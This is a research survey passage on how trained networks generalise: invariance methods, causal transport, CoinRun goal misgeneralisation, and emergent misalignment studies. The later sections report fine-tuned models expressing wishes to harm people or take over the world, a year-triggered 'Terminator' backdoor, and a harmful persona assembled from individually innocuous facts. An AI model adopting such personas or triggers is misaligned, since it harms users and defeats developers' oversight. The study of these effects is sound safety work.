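### Uncertainty as a hidden part of the environment

In the CoinRun experiments, making the agents act more randomly during training improved their scores on new levels more than any of the standard remedies tested. This seems odd at first, because an agent that can see everything relevant should not need to act randomly. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*.

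Their main example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can either look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to use the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, although this was never the best policy in training.

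Because the map gives the otters' location, the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent observes the full state of its environment. Every MDP has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. In a partially observed MDP, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden, and the best policy may need memory or randomness. Ghosh and colleagues show that limited training in effect turns an MDP into a POMDP, because several environments are compatible with the training data and the agent cannot observe which one it is in. They call this an epistemic POMDP, since it is caused by the agent's lack of knowledge.

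To define it, we give each possible MDP M a prior probability and update these probabilities on the training data D. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP starts with a random draw of one M from the updated distribution. The agent then acts in M until the episode ends, without observing which M it is. If J_M(π) is the expected reward of a policy π in M, the policy's expected reward in the epistemic POMDP is

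J(π) = E[J_M(π) | D],

which averages over the environments that are still possible. This is also the reward to expect from π at deployment, provided that the prior is right. A policy that maximises J(π) is therefore the best one on average for an unknown environment.

A guessing game shows what such a policy may look like. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. Suppose that after training, the probabilities for a new picture are 0.6 for a shirt, 0.3 for a coat and 0.1 for a dress. A policy that always answers "shirt" is right on the first guess 60 per cent of the time, but otherwise repeats the same mistake forever. A policy that guesses shirt, then coat, then dress makes 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory cannot rule out its earlier guesses, but it can guess at random.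 Its best strategy is to guess each item with probability proportional to the square root of 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1 respectively, which gives about 1.7 wrong guesses on average.

Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on a game of this kind, and it learned to repeat its first guess. They compared it with a version that guessed at random after a first mistake and another that worked by elimination. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the standard algorithm did worst on new pictures.

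The best policy under uncertainty may take an action that is not the best one in any possible environment. In every possible zoo, going straight to the otters would be more reliable than looking through the windows, but the robot does not know where they are. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is, so adding it everywhere is not a general solution. Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods that ignore this uncertainty can do arbitrarily badly.

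LEEP is a practical method that trains four policies, each on a different random resample of the training levels, and penalises each one for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, the standard algorithm got worse on new levels as training went on and ended below the random policy it had started from, but LEEP avoided this decline.

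The resamples contain only training levels. If the coin is on the right in every training level, it is on the right in every resample, and nothing in the data makes the four policies differ on a level where it is on the left. The ideal epistemic POMDP would take such levels into account, but only if the prior gives them some probability.

### Environments as evidence about causes

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, recommend learning from the differences between training environments rather than treating them as interchangeable, as random sampling does. Suppose that 80 per cent of the cow photos from one country show green pasture, and 90 per cent of those from another. A developer who shuffles all the photos together sees only that green pasture is a good sign of a cow. Keeping the countries separate lets her see that the link varies, so it may fail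 elsewhere, for instance when a cow stands on a beach.

They explain the idea with a small model of three quantities, which we can think of as rainfall, the height of a river and the reading of a gauge:

height = rainfall + noise with variance σ²

reading = height + error with variance 1

The variance of rainfall is also σ². The task is to predict the height as a weighted sum of the other two quantities, using data from one environment where σ² is 10 and another where it is 20. The table shows the best weights.

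| The rule uses | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| rainfall only | 1 | 1 |
| gauge only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| both | 0.09 for rainfall, 0.91 for gauge | 0.05 for rainfall, 0.95 for gauge |

Only the rule that uses rainfall alone has the same weight in both environments. It relies on the cause of the river's height, rainfall, and ignores the effect, the gauge reading. If the gauge sticks at a million in a new environment, the rule that uses both is wrong by more than 900,000, while the rainfall rule works as before. However, ignoring the gauge while it works makes predictions less accurate. When σ² is 10, the mean squared error is 10 for rainfall alone and 0.91 for both together.

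In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction. It assumes that the target always depends on its direct causes in the same way, though environments may differ in many other ways. The method searches for a set of variables whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this does not suit the river example, where the noise itself varies. The search also becomes impractical with many variables, since 20 variables have about a million subsets. For photos, the relevant causes are objects in the world, which do not correspond to single pixels.

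Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore lets a neural network construct its own features. It looks for features that predict well and for which the same classifier is the best one in every training environment. In practice, training minimises the sum, over all training environments, of

R(Φ) + λ·g².

Here R(Φ) is the error of the network Φ in an environment, and g is the rate at which this error would change if all the network's outputs were scaled up slightly. If g is not zero, more or less confident predictions would work better in that environment, so the network is not optimal there. λ sets how much weight a nonzero g gets.

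Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Coloured MNIST, a modified collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the label at random for a quarter of the images, so a classifier that reads every digit correctly predicts the label 75 per cent of the time. They coloured the images so that red matched label 1 and green matched label 0 in 80 per cent of cases in the first training environment, 90 per cent in the second and only 10 per cent in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training but is usually wrong at test. However, the relationship between colour and label differs between the two training environments, while shape predicts the label with 75 per cent accuracy in both.

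| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

IRM's accuracy is about 17 points lower in training and about 50 points higher at test. The network that never sees colour scores only about 6 points higher than IRM at test, and its developer had to know in advance that colour was misleading.

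IRM should favour shape over colour only if shape has the more stable link to the label. If colour's link to the label were constant and shape's varied, IRM should choose colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes experiments on this reversed case, where the practical version of IRM fails most clearly. The method also depends on training environments that differ in the right respect. If every training camera produces red pixels, "dog" and "dog XOR yellow pixel" are equally invariant.

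### How many environments does invariance require?

Two environments were enough for Coloured MNIST, where colour is the only misleading feature. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee only for linear models, and it requires many more environments. If the input consists of d numbers and the learned features span r dimensions, the theorem requires d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments. For 100 numbers and 10 dimensions, this is 100 environments.

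In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found a sharp threshold in the number of training environments that linear IRM needs in a simple model. Each example has some invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way everywhere, and some environmental features, whose average values for each label change between environments. The learner observes a linear mixture of all these features and has unlimited data from each training environment. If there are more training environments than environmental features, linear IRM finds the best rule that uses only the invariant features. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features.

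With too few training environments, a combination of environmental features can look invariant when it isn't. Suppose photos of dogs and cats have two such features, the amount of grass and the size of the animal's collar, measured on scales where zero is average. In one town, dogs average 3 for grass and 1 for collars. In another, they average 1 for grass and 3 for collars. Cats have the opposite values, and the noise is the same everywhere. Each feature changes between the towns, but their sum averages 4 for dogs and −4 for cats in both, so it looks invariant. In a town where dogs average −2 on both scales, a rule that uses the sum misclassifies most dogs as cats. Training data from a third town, where dogs average 1 on both scales, would have shown that the sum varies. But with three environmental features, three towns would generally leave another misleading combination.

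Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than there are training environments. They show that a rule based only on environmental features can then have a lower training error than the intended rule. Choosing the most accurate rule among those that appear invariant across the training environments can therefore worsen generalisation.

For non-linear models, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a rule that nearly minimises IRM's objective and almost always agrees with the intended rule in training. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a rule from ordinary training. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed there, the rule is almost always wrong. Like "all emeralds are grue", it fits past observations but fails on new ones. The proof shows only that such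 a rule exists, and a network might not learn it in practice, but IRM's objective gives almost no reason to prefer the intended rule.

### Specialised methods against ordinary training

Researchers have proposed many methods for learning from several environments, often testing them under different conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three procedures for choosing a model's settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete without such a procedure, because adjusting the settings to do well in the test environment uses information that a learner would not have about an unobserved environment. They found that ordinary training, when carefully implemented, matched the best results on all the datasets.

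*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* later reported small differences between methods on five of these datasets. Each figure is the average accuracy when each environment in turn is used for testing and the others for training. Ordinary training reaches 63.3 per cent, IRM 61.6 and a method called MLDG 63.6. IRM is 7 points behind ordinary training on one dataset, and its 1.5-point lead on another is within the margin of error.

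*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers a possible explanation. The penalties in specialised methods may raise the training error and so harm performance everywhere. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training error. This may help on the usual benchmarks, but it does not suit Coloured MNIST, where the intended rule has a higher training error than a rule based on colour.

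Arjovsky and colleagues had already given another reason why ordinary training might do well. In many image datasets, people assigned the labels by looking at the images, so the relation between image and label is much the same in every environment. If they are right, methods like IRM should be most useful when the label comes from something other than the image, as when a program must predict a biopsy result from an X-ray.

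*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that any algorithm with a guarantee for new environments must encode causal structure. But in the proof, a feature is causal if its relation to the answer is the same in every environment, so the conclusion is largely true by definition. In the river example, suppose that only the variance of rainfall differs between environments. The best weights for rainfall and gauge together are then the same everywhere, so a rule that uses the gauge, an effect of the river's height, generalises and is more accurate than the causal rule. Ignoring the gauge helps only if the gauge or the noise might change.

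In Aaronson and colleagues' census experiment, also from 2026, limiting the number of features improved only slightly on ordinary model selection. Neither result gives developers much reason to expect a specialised method to do much better than well-tuned ordinary training.

### Transporting a result to a particular environment

IRM looks for one rule that works in every environment, but developers often have a particular target environment in mind and know something about how it differs from the ones they have studied. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability determines when that knowledge is enough to apply a result from the studied environments to the target. It represents two environments with a shared causal diagram, which shows what affects what, and marks where they may differ. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025)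 uses a similar description, in which there is a shift on a variable if the mechanism that produces its value has changed or the unobserved influences on it have a new distribution.

Suppose a trial in one city finds that 80 per cent of patients under 60 recover with a certain drug, and 40 per cent of older patients. Three quarters of the city's patients are under 60, so 70 per cent recover overall. In a second city, only a quarter of the patients are under 60. If the cities differ only in their patients' ages, the recovery rate in the second city follows from the formula

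P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z).

P stands for probabilities in the first city and P\* for those in the second, y is recovery, and z is the age group. do(x) means that doctors give the drug to everyone, which may lead to a different recovery rate from the one seen among people who happen to take it. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5, so half of the patients in the second city will recover. Nobody has to repeat the trial in that city, because the only data needed from there are the patients' ages.

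Suppose instead that the records show whether patients booked online, but not how old they are. Younger patients book online more often. In the first city, 75 per cent of patients book online, and 80 per cent of these recover, against 40 per cent of the others. In the second city, only 25 per cent book online, because the hospital has a bad website. The patients are just as young, so the true recovery rate is still 70 per cent, but the formula gives 50. All the recorded numbers are the same as before, so the developer cannot tell from the data whether to use the formula, and has to know why the cities differ.

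For some diagrams, no formula exists, but the data may still put bounds on the answer. Bellot and colleagues cite such bounds by James Robins, Charles Manski and Pearl. For example, suppose that 60 per cent of patients have normal blood pressure, that 80 per cent of these recover from some disease, and that a treatment would give everyone normal blood pressure. If the treatment changes nothing for patients who already have normal blood pressure, those who recover in this group would make up 48 per cent of all patients. Anywhere from none to all of the other 40 per cent might recover, so the total lies between 48 and 88 per cent.

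### The extrapolator's circle

To use transportability, researchers must know in which respects the new environment differs. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the difficulty with this the extrapolator's circle. Before extending a result from one population to another, researchers must know that the two are alike in the relevant causal respects. But if they knew that much about the second population, they would apparently already know the answer and would not need to study the first.

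Steel argues in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) that a partial comparison can be enough. In his method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the steps of a causal process in a population they can study. They then compare it with the target population only at the steps where important differences are likely. They can often skip earlier steps, because any difference there that matters should also appear at a later step. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. Nobody could run that experiment on people, but biochemists can compare how the livers of rats, mice and humans process the toxin, and humans are more like rats at the crucial steps.

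A developer who wants to use a diagnostic program at a second hospital could do something similar. Scans may differ because the hospitals use different scanners or image-processing software. If technicians scan the same test object at both hospitals and the finished images match, the developer has reason to think that neither difference matters. This test doesn't require any diagnoses from the second hospital.

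However, this comparison would miss a difference that does not affect the test object, such as a disease that looks different in another population. So Steel's method escapes the circle only if researchers have good reason to think they know where the important differences are. Such reasons are local facts of the kind Norton's material theory relies on, and people learn them from earlier comparisons.

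### Robust agents and causal models

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that makes optimal decisions under a wide enough range of shifts in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. This means that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions, but the agent need not store anything like a diagram. Bellot and colleagues cite the theorem to support describing AI systems with causal models, which they use to study how far an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in other environments.

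For example, an agent bets on whether a plant will flower after a gardener fertilises it, and an observer wants to reconstruct p, the probability of flowering that the agent bases its bets on. The observer describes a shifted environment to the agent, in which someone cuts off all the buds with probability q and otherwise leaves the plant alone. The plant then flowers with probability (1 − q)p, so an optimal agent bets on flowering as long as this exceeds one half. If the agent changes its bet when q reaches 0.375, then 0.625p = 0.5, and p is 0.8. By varying the interventions, the observer can also find out which variables affect which others.

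The theorem covers only the variables that matter to the agent's reward, and it assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect them. It also requires that the best decision vary with the shift, since an agent that can always make the same decision does not need to know why things happen. The agent must receive a description of each shift or have another way to adapt to it. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, they reveal an approximate model.

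Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the agent is already robust, and success in many similar environments does not show that it is. For example, an agent can complete nearly all of 16,000 CoinRun levels without encountering one where the coin has been moved.

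## Which rules do neural networks carry into new environments?

An agent trained only on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end could have learned either to fetch the coin or to run to the right, since both rules earn the same reward in training. Researchers can find out which rule the agent follows by building levels where the two rules lead to different actions. In such tests, game-playing agents, image classifiers and language models have often followed a rule that nobody intended.

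### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the end, next to a wall. On test levels with the coin in a random reachable place, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They carried over their skill at crossing levels but not the goal of getting the coin.

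An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident, so a raw success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a rerun in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. According to the paper, the extra 3.63 points plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava, not from seeking the coin.

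When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original result and adds that the training data need not cover every position. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level later found it anywhere in the level.

Variety did not always help so quickly. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, agents learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location was already an imperfect guide in training.

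Calling the CoinRun rule "run to the right" is also an inference, since the agents might have been heading for the wall. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agents ran straight through it all 114 times they reached it. The agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So the actor had learned to run right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, even though both were trained on the same levels.

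In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training data do not show whether colour or shape is the right feature, so choosing the gem is a failure only if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing how probable an agent's path is under policies that pursue some goal and under policies that pursue none. They average over the policies in each group, weighting them by prior probability. If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the goal-directed policies, they count the failure as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy was goal-directed when it went to the goal's old position, and a 0.07 probability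 when it had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation needs a prior over possible goals, and they acknowledge that it becomes impractical in large environments.

### Equal in testing, different under shift

In CoinRun, agents that started from different random weights all learned to run to the right. In other cases, the rule a network learns seems to depend on chance. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google studied this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained several copies of a model on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights. The copies did about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, but their results differed much more on tests with shifted data.

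One of their examples closely resembles the two cameras in the cats and dogs case. The models detected signs of diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina. Copies of the model were about equally accurate on familiar types of camera, but their accuracy varied more on a type missing from the training data. A hospital that chose among them by held-out accuracy could not have told which copy would work best with the new camera.

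D'Amour and colleagues call this condition underspecification, a case of what philosophers call underdetermination. An easy check is to train several copies and see whether they disagree on the new inputs. If they do, at least some of them are wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that they are right, since the CoinRun agents agreed on the wrong rule.

### From insecure code to general malice

Developers train a large language model to predict text, much of it from the web, and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. Afterwards, the model's answers to questions unrelated to code sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

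How often this happened depended on the questions. Betley and colleagues' best-known figure, about 20 per cent, comes from eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team picked these eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested, for instance to teach a class on security. The flaws alone therefore cannot explain the result. It also seems to matter whether the user asked for them.

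In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. For each domain, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any domain made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

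Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning on another model, o3-mini. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for inaccurate answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, so it could hardly have taught the model a whole malicious character. The researchers conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

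To look for this representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, was more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These results suggest that pre-training supplied the broad rule and that fine-tuning made the model use it.

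Most of these experiments use examples written by language models. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on data written by people, and found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

The unexpected rule need not produce malicious behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley et al. fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved in other contexts as if it were the nineteenth century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The old names fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone from that period would". *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes this behaviour among its targets and tests for it with 81 prompts, such as a question about what year it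 is.

A second experiment used 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. No single fact is harmful or identifies him, but the model adopted his persona after training on all of them. Someone who checks training examples one at a time may therefore approve a dataset that is harmful as a whole.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained the model to have the goals of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the destructive goals of the Terminator in the first film, which is partly set in that year. A behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger is called a backdoor. Usually, the training data contain both the trigger and the behaviour. Here they contained neither, and the model drew both from what it already knew about the films.

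### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

If every fine-tuning example gives bad advice on a medical question, the rules "give bad advice" and "give bad advice if the question is medical" fit the data equally well. The narrow rule adds a condition that never varies in training, like the pixel in "dog XOR yellow pixel". A bias towards simplicity may therefore favour the broad rule, even though the narrow one does less damage.

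Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied this choice in a series of papers. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters, and they could produce it with a very small change to a network. If W is one of the network's weight matrices, they replaced it with

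W + b·aᵀ,

where a and b are lists of numbers learned in fine-tuning. For an input x, the change adds (a·x)b to the output. It can therefore only move the output in the direction b or directly away from it, by an amount that depends on x.

A companion paper compared the average internal activity behind misaligned and aligned answers. The difference between the averages gives a direction in the space of activations. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice had similar directions, with a cosine similarity mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that such a direction from one model could be used to suppress misalignment in another.

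*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) shows that a model can learn the narrow rule, which is to give bad advice only within the training domain. The model learned it when training included a penalty for changing its answers to questions outside that domain. But the broad rule fitted the training data better for a weight change of the same size, and small random disturbances harmed that fit less. Training adjusts the existing weights in steps that reduce the error, so it is more likely to reach a rule that needs only a small change.

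Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that training simply switches on a general evil persona. Using the original models' internal representations, they measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data. The further away a prompt lay, the less harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. When they instructed the original models to act evil, the average correlation was close to zero. A language model scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings.

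They also found that the direction was similar across models trained on bad advice but quite different in models trained on flawed code. In one model trained on bad medical advice, 4.48 per cent of answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own direction lowered this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28 per cent.

The form of the data matters as well as its content. In one comparison, Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice. Across their datasets, the advice format caused much more misalignment than the code format, and changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5 per cent on average. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar contrast without fine-tuning. Eight pieces of risky financial content in the prompt led to misaligned answers 32.4 per cent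 of the time when they appeared as examples of an assistant's replies, but 0.7 per cent of the time when they appeared as documents.

So the broad rule covers more than "give bad medical advice" but less than "be evil everywhere". It most affects the model's answers to questions it represents as similar to its training data, and this similarity can include features of format that a developer might consider irrelevant.

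### Replications and failures to replicate

In one of the largest replications, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models separately on secure and insecure code, then compared how the two versions of each model completed 240 sentences about topics such as deception and power. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

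The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but it was consistent across two random seeds in only 2 of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment scores fell after training on insecure code in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two large open ones. This fits the idea that large models are more susceptible to insecure code.

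With other data, small models are susceptible too. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice, all 12 models they tested became more misaligned on their benchmark. The effect in the smaller models agrees with Turner and colleagues' findings. Larger models still changed more, and size correlated more strongly with misalignment than it did for code (0.90 against 0.67). But the medical result is less surprising than the code result, because the benchmark includes questions about harm and safety, which are closer to medical advice than to code.

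In the code experiments, the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping training at the last point before misalignment appeared kept an average of 93 per cent of the skill, and at least 90 per cent in five of the seven runs with misalignment. This suggests that models can learn the narrow rule first and that further training replaces it with the broad one. In the medical advice experiments, the skill and the misalignment developed at the same time, and no stopping point avoided misalignment while keeping 90 per cent of the skill.

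The effect also depends on the model's state before fine-tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure-code training made some versions of a model, saved at different stages of pre-training, more misaligned and others slightly safer. The effect changed direction repeatedly as pre-training went on.

Claims about reversing misalignment need similar caution. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples could restore alignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a different model on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. The misalignment rate dropped sharply after 40 good examples, and the second round of risky advice seemed to have little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the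 model misaligned again, so the apparent resistance had come largely from the difference in length.

A single misalignment rate can also hide what a model has learned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. They add that common tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment, and that the results depend on the choice of questions, judge and threshold.

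These studies leave little doubt that narrow training can have broad effects, and controls trained on correct answers show that fine-tuning alone does not explain them. But the frequency and breadth of these effects vary too much for a developer to assume that figures from one model apply to another.

### Behaviours that stay in one context

Sometimes a model keeps a new behaviour to the context in which it learned it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, investigated when this happens by varying the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. They taught two models four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins and confirming users' wrong answers. Each behaviour had 15 possible training prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. For each one, they measured how much more often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt than under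 other prompts:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

A behaviour learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other contexts, while the same behaviour learned under some unusual personas mostly stayed confined to those personas. Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues had measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Behaviour learned under prompts that moved it further tended to spread less, with correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Zhao and colleagues suggest that all contexts share a default persona, so training that changes this persona affects all of them.

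To test this explanation, the researchers trained a playful persona to answer ordinary text as the default persona would. A behaviour learned under the playful prompt then spread further. For confirming wrong answers, narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points. Training the playful persona to imitate other unusual personas reduced narrowness less, to between 11 and 14 points. This is better evidence than the correlation alone because the researchers changed the distance and observed the effect.

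### A preference for simple functions

The results from CoinRun and emergent misalignment suggest that networks tend to learn some rules over others that fit the training data equally well. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and colleagues have tried to measure this bias directly. They start by asking how often an untrained network with random weights computes each possible function.

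A single artificial neuron illustrates the idea. Let x be 1 for a dog and y be 1 for a yellow pixel, as before. The neuron outputs 1 if

w₁x + w₂y + c > 0,

and 0 otherwise. Suppose we draw w₁, w₂ and c independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero. With two yes-or-no inputs, there are 16 possible functions. If they were equally common, each would have a share of 6.25 per cent. One can calculate the real shares from the angles between the planes where the output changes.

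| Kind of function | How many there are | Share of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| always gives the same answer | 2 | 55.4% |
| copies or reverses one input, such as "dog" | 4 | 19.2% |
| treats one combination differently from the other three, such as "dog and yellow pixel" | 8 | 25.4% |
| XOR or its reverse | 2 | 0% |

The rule "dog" has a share of about 4.8 per cent. A single neuron cannot compute "dog XOR yellow pixel", so that rule has a share of zero. Networks with more layers can compute it, but they are also strongly biased towards some functions.

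In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Louis examined small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would practically never come up twice. But random weights produced certain simple functions again and again. The researchers measured the complexity K(f) of a function f by how well its list of 128 outputs can be compressed. The probability of f was at most about

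2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b do not depend on f. The limit therefore falls exponentially as functions become more complex. It is only an upper limit, so some simple functions are also rare.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2020), Mingard and colleagues compared training a network with repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the data. They estimated how often each procedure would produce each function, and the two sets of probabilities were closely related. This suggests that much of a network's preference for some functions over others comes from its design and not from the details of training.

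In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025), Mingard, Louis and colleagues weakened some networks' bias towards simple functions by starting them with much larger random weights. These networks generalised worse when the target function was simple. Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so a network needs a strong bias to avoid them.

These experiments give some support to Ebtekar and colleagues' suggestion that neural networks have a bias like Occam's razor. But most of the direct measurements come from small networks, and what counts as simple depends on the inputs. If the neuron receives x XOR y instead of x, then "dog XOR yellow pixel" copies one input and has a share of 4.8 per cent, while "dog" has none. Goodman's riddle applies to networks too, with the architecture and the form of the data in place of a language.

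A preference for simple functions can also lead networks to rely on a spurious feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit above a photo of a vehicle. In training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. The networks relied on the digit, which is easier to recognise. When the researchers randomised the digits, accuracy fell to about chance, although the vehicles still matched the labels. Randomising the vehicles made almost no difference.

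In the Coloured MNIST experiment described earlier, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so minimising training error favoured using colour. Here the two features were equally accurate, and only the network's bias favoured the digit. Langosco and colleagues similarly expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that provide feedback more often.

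### How much skill survives novelty?

A network that has learned a useful skill may not be able to use it in an unfamiliar situation. This is hard to test in language models, which have trained on so much of the web that few situations are sure to be unfamiliar to them. The training data may include a benchmark question along with its answer. Developers can search the data for exact copies but may miss translations and paraphrases, and outsiders usually cannot search it at all.

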